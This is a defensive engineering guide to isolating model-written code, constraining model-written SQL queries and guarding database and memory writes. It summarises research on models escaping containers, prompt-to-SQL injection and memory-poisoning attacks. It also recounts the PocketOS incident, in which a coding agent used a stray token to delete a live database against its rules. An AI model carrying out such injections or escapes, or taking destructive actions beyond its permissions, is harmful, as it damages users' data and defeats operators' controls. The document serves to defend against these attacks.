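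A system-call filter blocks calls the program doesn't need. gVisor handles most calls in a separate program, which keeps the code away from the real kernel. A small virtual machine, such as one run by Firecracker, has its own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into several virtual ones, separates the virtual machine from the server.

| Option | What it isolates | Cost | How it has failed or could fail |
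|---|---|---|---|
| No generated code | There is no interpreter to reach | Developers must write each report | Someone adds a free-form calculation field |
| Restricted evaluator | Everything except simple expressions | Negligible time and memory, but few functions | The evaluator in LangChain ran arbitrary code |
| Filter inside the language | Functions on a forbidden list | Little time, but it blocks some harmless scripts | Researchers bypassed PandasAI's filter and Langroid's |
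| Container | Files, processes and network, but not the kernel | Start-up time for each run | Excess privileges, shared folders or kernel flaws |
| gVisor | As a container, plus most contact with the kernel | Slower system calls, and some programs don't work | A flaw in gVisor itself, or carelessly shared folders |
| Small virtual machine | A separate kernel behind a hypervisor | Start-up time, and memory for another kernel | A hypervisor flaw, shared folders or default passwords |

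The total delay from isolation depends on how often the application runs code. Liu and colleagues found that Auto-GPT ran significantly less efficiently because it used a separate container for every piece of code. If a virtual machine took five seconds to start, it would add five seconds a week to the repair firm's weekly report, but about 83 minutes a day to an assistant that ran code for each of 1,000 daily emails. Large providers can keep machines ready. A small firm should measure the delay on its own server before deciding that strong isolation is too slow.

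Two of the applications that Liu and colleagues tested ran the generated Python in the user's browser instead of on the server. This protects the server well, but it makes the first visit slow and limits the choice of libraries. It would not suit the repair firm well, because the script would run on the manager's computer, where the order data would also be.

### How well containers hold against current models

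A container has to withstand whatever code runs inside it, and capable models can now look for weaknesses themselves. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026), from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how well models can escape, using 18 tasks. In each, the researchers put a known weakness into a container's settings or software, gave a model a command line inside and told it to read a file outside. The model knew it was in a container but not which weakness was present. The container ran in a virtual machine, so a successful escape did no harm.

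Each model attempted each task five times. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 escaped in about half of their attempts. They did best on tasks that involved common mistakes, such as a container with too many privileges or write access to the server's folders. Both succeeded 40% of the time on medium-difficulty tasks, and neither succeeded at the two hardest levels. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

The results were out of date within two months of publication. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped at least once in every task. The comparison exaggerates the change somewhat, because Mythos could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt and the earlier models only 2.5 million. Escaping once in five attempts is also easier than escaping every time. Mythos failed 14 times, which would mean a success rate of about 84% if it made the same 90 attempts as the others. In all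 14 failures, the sandbox had crashed during the model's attack, so an unexplained crash deserves investigation.

The benchmark tests whether a model can find and use a weakness that is known to be there. It doesn't measure how many real containers have one, or how often a well-configured, fully updated container would fail. Still, the easiest weaknesses are ordinary configuration mistakes, and Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat a plain Docker container as insufficient by default. They also cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to use at least a hypervisor, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges.

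The experiment didn't test escapes from virtual machines, so it offers no comparable figure for them. However, models found four ways out that the researchers had not intended, and two of these used default login details on the surrounding virtual machine. An extra layer of isolation helps less if the code inside can log in to it.

A report script that runs once, without a network, is a weaker attacker than the models in this experiment, because those models could run a command, read the result and try something else for hours. The difference shrinks if the application sends error messages back to the model and runs each corrected version, so retries need a limit.

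### The Friday report script

Before building a sandbox, the repair firm's developers review the reports the manager has requested. Suppose 20 of the last 26 were variations on late repairs, repeat visits, parts used or appointments by district. The developers write those four as fixed reports, with choices for the district and dates, so the model never writes code for them. The model still writes scripts for the other requests, about one a month.

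For these, the developers use a container inside a small virtual machine. The software creates a new virtual machine for each run and deletes it afterwards. The script receives an exported copy of the data instead of a connection to the database, so it can't alter an order. If the firm has 30,000 orders and each takes 200 bytes in the export, the file is 6 megabytes, so modest limits are enough.

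| Resource | What the script gets | What the sandbox refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A read-only copy of districts, appliance types, dates and repair status | Names, addresses, order notes and the live database |
| Files | One output file of up to 1 megabyte | All other files on the server |
| Time | 30 seconds, and one retry after an error | Longer runs and further retries |
| Memory | 512 megabytes | Anything more |
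| Network | Nothing | All connections, including those to the firm's other services |
| Passwords and keys | Nothing | Everything the application uses to log in elsewhere |
| Software | Python and one library for tables, installed in advance | New packages and other programs |

The limits on time and memory are starting points. The developers should run a few months of past reports, measure what the largest one needs and set the limits somewhat higher. They also need to enforce the limits from outside the script, because code inside the sandbox could remove a limit that it controls.

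The manager will sometimes want something the table excludes, such as customers' reasons for cancelling, which are in the order notes. The developers could add the notes to the export for that report. The sandbox would still protect the server, but text written by strangers would reach the report page, and the manager would see details the firm had chosen to leave out.

The developers test the sandbox with a set of harmless scripts that should all fail. One tries to open a file outside its folder, another tries to contact a server that the firm owns, and others use too much time or memory. The developers run the set after each change to the server, since an update or a rushed fix can restore a permission without anyone noticing. They also record every timeout, refused connection and crash from real reports. One timeout probably means a clumsy script, but a refused connection is more suspicious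 because a genuine report has no reason to attempt one.

Even in a sandbox, a faulty or hijacked script could leave half the late repairs out of the report and finish normally. For important totals, ordinary code can count the same records and show its figure beside the script's, so the manager can see whether they differ.

The output file can also leak data, because the manager's browser has the internet connection that the sandbox lacks. If the script could write the web page, it could put order data in an image address, and the browser would send that data out of the firm when it requested the image. The script therefore produces only rows of text and numbers. Ordinary code limits their length, encodes every value and places them in a fixed page that loads no images from outside the firm.

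## Checking the database queries a model writes

The repair firm's report scripts work on an exported copy of the orders, so they can't touch the live database. But the firm's technicians want current answers, such as which of next week's jobs still need a part. Suppose the developers build a tool that lets technicians type in questions. The model writes a database query for each question, ordinary code runs it on the live data, and the model turns the result into a sentence. A sandbox is little help here because the query has to reach the live database.

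### What a parameterised query leaves open

The firm's order lookup is a parameterised query, with a question mark as the placeholder for the order number:

```sql
SELECT status FROM repairs WHERE order_number = ?
```

In the question box, the model writes the whole database query. It chooses the table, the columns and the condition, and whether to read records or delete them. The application could still pass the values separately, but the programmer has not fixed a query structure for the database engine to protect. If an injection leads the model to write a query for every customer's address, the database receives a correctly formed query. In *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) decided against the traditional tools for cleaning SQL because those tools protect a fixed template with gaps to fill, and a model can write plain SQL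 that has no template.

A developer can restore the template by not letting the model write SQL, which is the first recommendation Pedro and colleagues make. The model would instead pick a prepared query, such as "jobs missing a part", from a list and supply the dates. If the technicians ask a dozen kinds of question, a dozen prepared queries will serve them better than any of the controls below, which are for questions nobody foresaw.

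### Seven attacks on a job board

The main study of this problem, by Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2025), first appeared in 2023 as *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, and a revised version followed at a software engineering conference in 2025. The first version uses the term "prompt-to-SQL injection" for a prompt injection that makes a model write a harmful query. The researchers built a small job board with one table of users and one of job postings. Its chatbot used LangChain and GPT-3.5 to turn visitors' questions into queries. The chatbot's database account could read and change everything, so the model was the only safeguard.

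The researchers tested two kinds of chatbot, one using LangChain's "SQL chain," which runs one query for each question, and one using its "SQL agent," which can run several. They tried three attacks against LangChain's standard prompt. For the others, they added written restrictions, such as a ban on changing data or a rule that users may see only their own records. They ran each attack 30 times, with the model set to vary its output as little as possible.

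| Attack | Where the attacker's text was | Success, one query | Success, several queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | Chat, standard prompt | 100% | 100% |
| Change another user's record | Chat, standard prompt | 100% | 100% |
| Copy the table of users | Chat, standard prompt | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a table despite a ban on changes | Chat, restricted prompt | 100% | 100% |
| Read another user's data despite a ban | Chat, restricted prompt | 100% | 100% |
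| Give other visitors a false answer | Job posting, restricted prompt | 100% | 60% |
| Replace another user's email address | Job posting, restricted prompt | Not possible | 100% |

Against the standard prompt, the researchers only had to ask for the change or the data, and the chatbot complied. The written restrictions stopped some simple attempts. When a user asked for someone else's email address, the model wrote a query that required the record to belong to both the user and the other person, so it returned nothing. But a user who claimed to be the other person got the address.

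The last attack in the table did the most harm. When a visitor asked about job postings, the agent read one that contained hidden instructions. It followed them and replaced another user's email address with the attacker's, then answered the visitor's question without mentioning the change. The attacker could then take over that user's account through password recovery.

A rate of 100% means the wording the researchers settled on worked in every run. Other wordings failed, so the rate isn't the chance that a random attacker would succeed. The conference version gives the same rates but reports 20 runs of each attack instead of 30.

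The researchers then tried the attacks on GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2, Vicuna, Guanaco and Tulu, and succeeded in nearly every case they could test. Guanaco and Tulu were too unreliable to run the agent. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the victim's email address, but then either revealed the attack in the answer or repeated the change in an endless loop. That attack failed on GPT-4 in the first version of the study but worked in the second. The results for different models are only loosely comparable because the researchers rewrote most of the prompts to suit each model.

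All seven models are old, and in 2026 similar simple wording no longer worked on the newer models that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested. But their TicketOracle experiment involved web addresses, and they leave a database version to future work. Better resistance to injection also does little to stop the first three attacks, because if an application lets anyone ask for the table of users, a model that returns it is working as intended.

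### Five existing applications

For the conference version, Pedro and colleagues installed five open-source applications on their own machines and hired two security analysts to attack them. Each analyst had up to three hours per application. When each type of attack is counted separately for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 applicable combinations.

The applications' own code had ruled out some other combinations. Dataherald blocked any query that changed data, which prevented both the direct deletion and the planted change of address. Na2SQL ran exactly one query per question, so a planted instruction could not trigger a second. Both restrictions worked regardless of the model, but neither stopped a false answer planted in the data, an attack that succeeded against all five applications.

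GPT-4 was generally harder to attack than GPT-3.5. *Words Become SQL*, a later magazine article by Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025), calls this incidental and advises developers not to depend on it. The article also cites three published flaws in frameworks that ran model-written queries with little filtering. Public reports of anyone destroying a customer database this way remain rare, which the article attributes to limited disclosure and the novelty of these systems. The evidence shows that the attacks are practical but gives little indication of how often criminals use them.

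### Four defences and what each one stopped

Pedro and colleagues tested four defences on a bookshop application with about 212,000 books and two million reviews.

A database role is a named set of permissions that the database enforces. The researchers gave the chatbot its own connection with a read-only role, and kept a second connection with full permissions for the rest of the application. A hijacked model could still write a command to delete a table, but the database would reject it.

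Query rewriting narrows what a query can read. Suppose user 5 gets the model to ask for everyone's email address:

```sql
SELECT email FROM users
```

Before the query runs, ordinary code replaces the table's name with a smaller query:

```sql
SELECT email FROM (
  SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5
) AS users_alias
```

The inner query selects user 5's row, so the model's request applies only to that row. The developer lists the tables to protect and the condition for each. As with the order lookup, the user's number has to come from the login, not from the model.

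With preloading, the application fetches the user's own records and puts them in the prompt, so the model has less need to query the database. This suits small amounts of data, because a longer prompt costs more and takes longer to process. In the conference version's software, the model could still send a query if it found the preloaded data insufficient, so firm protection also requires the application to remove the model's access to the tables.

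The last defence is a guard model, which checks the query's results. The table shows which attacks each defence stopped.

| Attack | Restricted role | Query rewriting | Preloading | Guard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | Yes | – | – | – |
| Change another user's record | Yes | – | – | – |
| Copy the table of users | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Delete a table despite a ban | Yes | – | – | – |
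| Read another user's data despite a ban | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Give other visitors a false answer | – | – | – | Yes |
| Replace another user's email address | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Average added time | Negligible | 1.87 ms | 0.7 ms | About 0.4 s |

Covering all seven attacks requires the restricted role, the guard, and either rewriting or preloading. The restricted role covers four attacks, more than any other single defence, and is the only one that stops the deletions. Only the guard stops the false answer. Those two together still let an attacker read other people's data, which either rewriting or preloading prevents.

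They cover only these seven attacks, however. The seven don't include, for example, slowing the database down with a resource-heavy query, or using a planted instruction to read private data and send it out through another tool.

Delay is a poor reason to leave out any of the fast defences. Without a guard, the chatbot took between 1.6 and 5.2 seconds to answer the test questions, so rewriting a query, which took 1.87 milliseconds, added at most about 0.1%. The guard added between 8% and 20%. The conference version reports 0.7 milliseconds for a different defence, a query check, and gives no figure for preloading. Users would not notice the delay from either the rewrite or the check in a chat.

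### The false answer that only the guard caught

The planted false answer gets past the other defences because the query is legitimate. A visitor asks for job postings, the model writes an ordinary query, and the database returns rows that anyone may read. One of those rows contains an instruction to report that there are no jobs. The model follows it and gives the visitor a false answer, but the attack doesn't change the data.

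A guard can miss such a row. Pedro and colleagues improved theirs by giving it the user's question along with the results and having it write out its reasoning before deciding. With GPT-3.5, detection of 60 attacks from the analysts rose from 55% to 100%. A faster version caught 99.55% of 1,120 attacks, missing about five. A language model produced many of these by rewording the analysts' attacks, and nobody adapted an attack to the finished guard. The guard raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2%.

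When a question has a factual answer, developers have a more reliable option: ordinary code can display the database rows in a table, with the model's summary beneath. A visitor who sees 12 postings above a sentence saying there are none will know something is wrong. The application can also keep free text out of the results. Neither measure works when someone asks what customers are complaining about, because the model then has to read what strangers wrote.

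### Permissions inside the database

In the conference version, the researchers' software doesn't include database roles, because it is an extension to LangChain and a developer has to set up roles in the database itself. The software instead checks queries in the application and accepts only those that read data. This check stopped the same four attacks as the role. A firm that controls its own database can use both, and Pedro and colleagues recommend combining protections in the application and the database. If a programmer makes a mistake in the check, the role will still block the change.

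A read-only role might still change a table by calling a function, a small program stored in the database, because some functions run with their author's permissions. The administrator should withdraw the role's permission to call any such function that the chatbot doesn't need.

PostgreSQL, the database Pedro and colleagues used, can limit a role to certain columns, although they describe permissions as applying only to whole tables. An administrator can also hide data with a view, a saved query that behaves like a table. The administrator can give the model's role access only to a view that leaves out names and addresses, or to one that holds only totals. Pedro and colleagues go further and advise keeping sensitive information in separate tables or databases that the model cannot reach.

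Row-level security controls which rows a role can see. The administrator attaches a condition to a table, and the database applies it to every query from that role, whoever wrote the query. In PostgreSQL, a rule that limits technicians to their own jobs could look like this:

```sql
ALTER TABLE jobs ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_jobs ON jobs FOR SELECT
  USING (technician_login = current_user);
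```

Here `current_user` is the database login making the query. If the model's query selects all jobs, the technician gets only the rows with their own login on them. Row-level security has much the same effect as query rewriting, but the database engine applies the rule itself, while rewriting depends on a parser in the application finding every mention of every protected table. Rewriting is more useful with a database that lacks row-level security.

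PostgreSQL exempts some accounts from row-level security rules, including administrators and, normally, the table's owner. An application that connects as the owner therefore gets no protection from the rules, even if they look correct. Views can create a similar gap because, by default, they read the underlying table with the permissions of the view's owner, so they may show rows that the person asking shouldn't see.

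Large services often use one database login for all their customers and record the current customer's identity in a setting on the connection. The row rule then relies on that setting, so a model-written query must not be able to change it. Separate logins avoid this problem and are practical for 12 technicians, but they are awkward for 30,000 customers.

Row rules can also mislead honest users. If a technician asks how many repairs the firm completed in May, the database counts only that technician's jobs, and the model may present the number as the firm's total. The application can prevent this by adding a fixed line to each answer, such as "Based on your own jobs".

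### The Supabase demonstration

In mid-2025, the group General Analysis demonstrated what can happen when an agent's account is exempt from row rules. Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases and publishes an MCP server that lets coding assistants query them. Willison (2025) quotes the group's write-up in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

In the scenario, a developer asks the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Customers write these tickets, and an attacker has filed one that contains instructions to the model. The assistant is using Supabase's "service role", which bypasses all row-level security. It reads a private table of access tokens, which let software log in to other services, and copies the contents into the ticket as a new message, where the attacker can read them.

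Willison describes the Supabase server as a single tool that combined private data, a stranger's instructions and a way to send data out. An attacker usually finds these in separate tools that a user has connected to the same assistant.

Supabase's September reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), states that no customer had reported a leak through the MCP server. It also disputes that the server bypasses row-level security, but concedes that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did in this case. The two accounts are compatible because the database enforced its rules as configured, and that configuration exempted the agent.

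Supabase had wrapped query results in warnings to the model, tested these warnings on weaker models and experimented with classifiers. It acknowledged that these defences reduced the risk without eliminating it. Its main advice now is never to connect an agent directly to production data, meaning a business's live records, and to use test databases or anonymised copies instead.

The server also has a read-only mode. Willison notes that this stops an attacker from getting data out through the database, since the agent can no longer write to the ticket. Supabase still considers prompt injection the main concern in this mode, because the model can read private data and disclose it in its output. For instance, if the assistant has a tool that fetches web pages, it could send the data out in a web request.

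According to Supabase, read-only mode runs queries as a read-only PostgreSQL user and disables the other tools that make changes. Another setting limits the server to one project. Supabase recommends both settings, and the addresses its dashboard generates include them. However, the sample configuration on the server's GitHub page includes neither, so a developer who copies it gets a server that can change data in every project in the account.

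The repair firm shouldn't use this server for its question box. Supabase's developer guide, *Model context protocol (MCP)*, warns against giving customers or other end users access to the server, because it acts with the developer's permissions. The technicians also need live data, which Supabase advises against connecting. A firm that still wants to give end users access to live data has to build a much narrower connection.

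Tansive, a supplier of access controls for agents, demonstrates its own product with an example that divides database permissions between two agents. The agent for support staff can read and write only tickets and their messages. The agent for the engineers who run the systems has wider permissions but can't read tables with user data, so text from customers is less likely to reach it. Ordinary database roles can divide permissions in the same way.

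### Checking the structure of a query

Besides limiting an account's permissions, a system can check the structure of each query before it reaches the database. A parser turns the query into a tree that shows the type of command and every table, column and function in it. Ordinary code then compares the tree with an allow-list. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend such checks together with read-only roles and lists of permitted tables.

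Searching the text for forbidden words is a poor substitute. It would reject a harmless question about orders with the status "deleted", and it could pass a query that reads a forbidden table without using any forbidden word. For the question box, the check could apply these rules:

- The text contains exactly one statement, and that statement only reads data, including in any smaller queries inside it.
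- Every table and column is on the technicians' list.
- Every function is on a short list, such as those that count, add up or compare dates.
- The query changes no settings on the connection.
- If the parser can't understand part of the query, the application refuses the whole query.

The parser should come from the same product and version as the database, so that it doesn't misread a line the way the flawed AWS tool's check did. It also helps to run a new query generated from the approved tree instead of the model's text, so that the database receives only what the check examined.

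An application's check on queries can fail even when the application is labeled read-only. Datadog Security Labs audited the reference MCP server for PostgreSQL, which Anthropic had published as read-only and has since archived, and found a flaw that allowed arbitrary SQL statements. A flaw like this does much less damage if the server's database account has no permission to change anything.

The firm should log every query that the check or the database rejects. If the database rejects a query that the check allowed, their rules differ, and a developer should find out why.

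### Limits on rows and time

In the study, LangChain's standard prompt included an instruction to limit the number of results unless the user asked for a specific number. The model could ignore this instruction, and the attack that copied the table of users succeeded every time. The application can enforce a limit by reading a fixed number of rows from the result and discarding the rest. It should also cap the total length, because one row can hold a lot of text. In some of the five applications that Pedro and colleagues tested, a cap on result length also made planted instructions harder to use, because less of the attacker's text reached the model.

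A row limit slows copying without preventing it. If each query can return 200 rows, someone with access to all 30,000 of the firm's orders could copy them with 150 queries. A daily allowance for each user makes copying much slower, and the firm has reason to call a technician who suddenly reaches it.

Time limits protect the database from queries that run too long, whether because of an attack or a model's mistake. A query that compares every order with every other order would make 900 million comparisons on 30,000 orders, and could slow the booking page for customers. PostgreSQL can cancel a query after a set time. The application should also enforce its own limit, because a connection can change its PostgreSQL time limit unless the structural check forbids it. Running the technicians' questions on a continuously updated copy of the database would protect the booking page better, but would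 require another server.

### The technicians' question box

The developers give each of the 12 technicians a separate database login. Each login can read seven columns of the jobs table, which hold dates, numbers and values from fixed lists. Row-level security limits each login to that technician's jobs. The office manager, who is allowed to see every district, gets a view with totals and no customer details.

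The 200-row limit covers more than six weeks of jobs for a technician who has 30 a week, so it will rarely matter. Ordinary code draws the rows as a table in the box, with the model's sentence beneath. The box can't change a job, so a technician who wants to move an appointment uses the existing form, which has its own checks.

The developers test the controls with queries they write themselves. They send each query through the application, then directly to the database under a technician's login. Without the direct test, a working structural check could hide that someone had forgotten to switch on row-level security.

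| Test query | Through the application | Directly to the database |
|---|---|---|
| Next week's jobs | The technician's own jobs | The technician's own jobs |
| All jobs, with no condition | At most 200 of the technician's own jobs | All of the technician's own jobs and nobody else's |
| Customers' telephone numbers | The check refuses it | The database refuses it |
| A change to an appointment | The check refuses it | The database refuses it |
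| Two statements in one request | The check refuses it | Each statement gets only what the login allows |
| A permitted query that would run for a minute | Cancelled after five seconds | Cancelled after five seconds |

The jobs table has an eighth column, which holds the notes customers type when they book. Technicians would like to have it, but the developers exclude it from the model's queries because a customer could plant a false answer there, and a guard model would be the only defense. A technician who wants to know what noise a washing machine is making has to open the order and read the note.

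## Controlling what is saved to databases and memory

The technicians' question box only reads the database. The repair firm's email assistant also has to write to it, because customers move house and change appointments. A write can destroy a record or replace it with a false one, and the damage remains after the conversation ends. A write can also store hostile text in a record, and whoever opens that record later may have more permissions than the person who supplied the text. For example, a customer's text might reach a manager who can approve refunds when the manager opens the customer's order.

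### A permitted change with a false value

Suppose a customer's email claims that a manager agreed to extend an expired warranty, and the assistant sets the order's warranty field to "yes". The database accepts the change because the order exists, "yes" is a valid value, and the assistant's account may update orders. Database permissions control which accounts may change a column, but they don't check whether the new value is true.

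The customer could do this by lying, without a prompt injection. A clerk might also have believed the lie, but would probably have asked which manager. The claim is also more convincing in the database than it was in the email, because a technician who sees "warranty: yes" will assume that a colleague checked. Saving a stranger's words therefore moves them across a trust boundary, a point where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one and needs checking.

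### Memory as a database

Many assistants have a long-term memory, which stores notes from one conversation and adds them to the prompt in later ones. Whether it is a table, a folder of files or a searchable index, this memory is a database that the model both writes and reads, often without anyone looking at the entries.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark from November, defines the memory after session *t* as *M*<sub>t</sub> = *U*(*M*<sub>t−1</sub>, *τ*<sub>t</sub>), where *τ*<sub>t</sub> is the record of that session and *U* is whatever the software does to extract, merge and save information. Before each new session, the software searches the memory left by the previous session. Hostile text that arrives by email in session 4 can therefore take effect from memory in session 5 at the earliest, when the email may no longer be in the prompt.

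An attack on memory succeeds only if the software saves the attacker's information and retrieves it for a later request, and the model then uses it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) measures these three stages separately. The software may summarise or rewrite what it saves, so a search of the memory for known attack phrases could find nothing.

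*When Agents Remember Too Much* (July 2026) described an attack called GhostWriter, in which a poisoned stored entry has no effect until the user makes an ordinary request, such as sending an email. The software retrieves the entries that best match the request, including the poisoned one, and the model may then add the attacker's address to the message. A filter that checks only the user's new request would miss the attack, because the request itself is harmless.

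Zhang and colleagues published another attack, MemGhost, the same month. Callahan reports in *MemGhost Attack Turns Agent Memory Into a Permanent Backdoor* that a single crafted email succeeded 87.5% of the time and that every defence tested failed. The result covers only those defences, so it can't establish the claim in Callahan's headline that nothing stops the attack.

Success rates in this field are easy to misread because they may refer to different stages of an attack. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) got assistants to store false memories up to 99.8% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6, but those figures cover only the first stage, storage. If the software retrieved 60% of the stored entries at the right moment and the model acted on half of those, the whole attack would succeed about 30% of the time.

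*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 50.46% across two agents and finds that existing defences against prompt injection do not address memory poisoning. One reason it gives is that software retrieves memory entries without verifying where they came from. Entries about how to carry out a task are especially valuable to an attacker because they directly control what the agent does.

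Ordinary testing can miss a saved entry that takes effect only when a particular subject comes up. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which one email plants an entry that stays inactive until the user discusses a topic such as finance, health or identity. The agent then sends private data to the attacker. A tester who asked only about appointments would see nothing unusual.

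A poisoned entry doesn't have to contain an instruction. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an example from the security company Forcepoint, in which hidden text in a document recommends a certain travel agency for urgent changes. The assistant saves this as a fact about the user's organisation. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends the agency. A classifier that looks for commands could let this text through both when it is saved and when it is recalled.

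### A forged request to the memory store

An attacker may also be able to write to the memory without going through the model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian constructed an example in the form of a forged request for a false payment address. They did not observe or test this attack, but each step relies on a familiar weakness.

The first failure is that the web server accepts the request without confirming that the user intended it. Standard defences include an unpredictable token in each genuine request, a check on which site the request came from, and restrictive settings for the cookies that keep a user logged in. The second failure is that the assistant treats the stored entry as reliable. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend asking the user to confirm important memory updates, and preventing any entry from overriding safety policies, decisions about transactions or limits on tools. An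 application that follows this advice would take payment addresses from its accounts records, whatever the memory contained.

### Named operations and rules for each field

The firm's first assistant could change every field of every order. The developers now replace that access with a few named operations that accept typed fields. For example, `request_address_change` takes an order number, a house number and a postcode. The model can't use it to set a warranty or to change two orders at once. The database enforces the same limits, as it does with the read-only roles for the question box.

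| Data | What the assistant may do | Who else may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Move it to a free slot | Office staff |
| Delivery address | Request a change | Office staff, after the checks below |
| Warranty, price and repair status | Nothing | Office staff and technicians |
| Order notes | Attach a link to the customer's email | Office staff and technicians |
| Customer's preferences | Choose a time of day and a contact method from fixed lists | The customer, after logging in |

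Under the row for order notes, the assistant saves a link to the original email, which removes one route for stored injections. It used to copy sentences from emails into the notes, where they looked like the firm's own words. The link takes the technician to the original message, with the sender's name at the top. This is slightly less convenient, and it works only if the software that produces the Friday report doesn't follow the links.

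The last row is the assistant's whole long-term memory. The assistant can save that a customer prefers mornings, but it has nowhere to save "always use this bank account". A personal assistant needs a more flexible memory, so its developers have to accept some free text and depend more on knowing where each entry came from.

### Provenance labels

A provenance label records where a saved value came from. At the repair firm, it contains the source email's identifier, the customer account that the mail software verified, the time, and whether a person approved the change. Ordinary code fills in the label, because if the model did, an injection could make it falsely write "approved by the manager".

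The software can then treat records according to their labels. For instance, it can keep customers' words out of the prompt that produces a report script, or ignore unapproved memory entries when a task involves money. Showing the label to the model and relying on it to respond correctly is much weaker, because the label is then just more text in the prompt, which the model may ignore.

Labels also help with cleanup. If the firm discovers a hostile email, it can find every record derived from that email, as long as the software keeps the labels when it combines entries. A summary of 20 notes should list all 20 sources and carry the lowest trust level among them. If one note turns out to be hostile, the software can delete the summary and write a new one from the other 19.

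A record can be false even when its label is correct, because customers lie and staff make mistakes. The label also covers only what the software recorded when it saved the value, so working out which inputs influenced that value during an agent's run requires separate tracking. Missing labels are a warning sign, because some part of the system is probably writing by an older route.

### Pending changes, volume limits and transactions

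If a change can wait, the assistant can stage it. For example, it saves a requested address in a separate table of pending changes, where it has no effect until the remaining checks succeed. Moving an appointment doesn't need staging, because a mistake causes a wasted visit at worst and the software emails the customer about every move.

The developers also limit the number of address changes. The firm normally gets about ten a day, so the software accepts at most 30 a day, then stops and alerts a manager. Without a limit, a fault could alter all 30,000 orders before anyone noticed. An attacker could use up the daily limit to block honest customers, so each account may request only one change a day.

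A transaction is a group of database changes that either all take effect or all fail. When staff approve a new address, one transaction updates the order, saves the old address in a history table and marks the request as finished. If the server crashes halfway, the database undoes the completed changes. The transaction also checks that it has changed exactly one order, and that the order still had the address the reviewer saw. If someone else has changed the address since then, the transaction fails and the reviewer has to review the request again.

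Transactions prevent half-finished changes, but they can still commit a false address. Once that happens, the database can't simply roll the transaction back, so the firm needs the history table to restore the old address. Correcting the record also won't bring back a van that has already left with the appliance.

### The PocketOS deletion

Broad write access can cause damage even when nobody is attacking. On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. When it had a problem with a login, it found a key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's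 hosting provider, in nine seconds.

Crane and Railway, who both have direct knowledge, describe the key as a Railway token. In a later report, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, Smith (2026) describes it as a key for Amazon Web Services, but the first-hand accounts are better evidence. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also delete data. Railway's Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to everything in the account.

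Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a safer token. Crane writes that every token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the creation process didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to the staging environment would probably have prevented the deletion. However, these scopes mainly limit where a token works, so a token for managing domains in the live environment might still have been able to delete the live data.

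Cursor seems not to have published its own account. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Cursor states in its general documentation that terminal commands need the user's approval by default, and describes the modes that relax this as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". Crane's account doesn't mention which mode PocketOS was using.

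According to Crane, the project's written rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands. After the deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed only the staging environment would be affected. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that this statement reads like a confession, but that a model produces such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation. The statement is weak evidence of why the agent acted. Railway's record of the request is much better evidence of what the agent did.

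PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Its customers had people arriving to collect cars and no record of their bookings, and Crane spent Saturday helping them reconstruct reservations from payments, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the missing data on Sunday, after about two days of disruption for PocketOS. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out.

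### Reversible deletion and separate backups

Railway already had a control that could have prevented most of this. When a customer deleted a volume through the website, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it. The agent used an older API, which erased the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that API and to the deletion of backups. A delay helps only if it covers every route to deletion, so developers should check old APIs and maintenance scripts as well as the delete buttons on a website.

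At the repair firm, deleting an order only marks it as deleted and hides it from normal searches. A separate account erases marked orders after 30 days, and the assistant's account cannot erase orders or change the date. The firm may have to erase personal data sooner if a customer asks, so a staff member handles those requests.

Blocking commands with names like "delete" is not enough, because other commands can also erase data. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, relays a developer's story from Reddit about Claude Opus 5, which had direct access to the live database of a personal project. The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure, and gave the live database as the tool's temporary one. The tool clears that database before starting, so it reset all 22 tables. Backups and other copies saved much of the content. Giving the agent a separate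 test database, and no access to the live one's password, would have prevented the loss.

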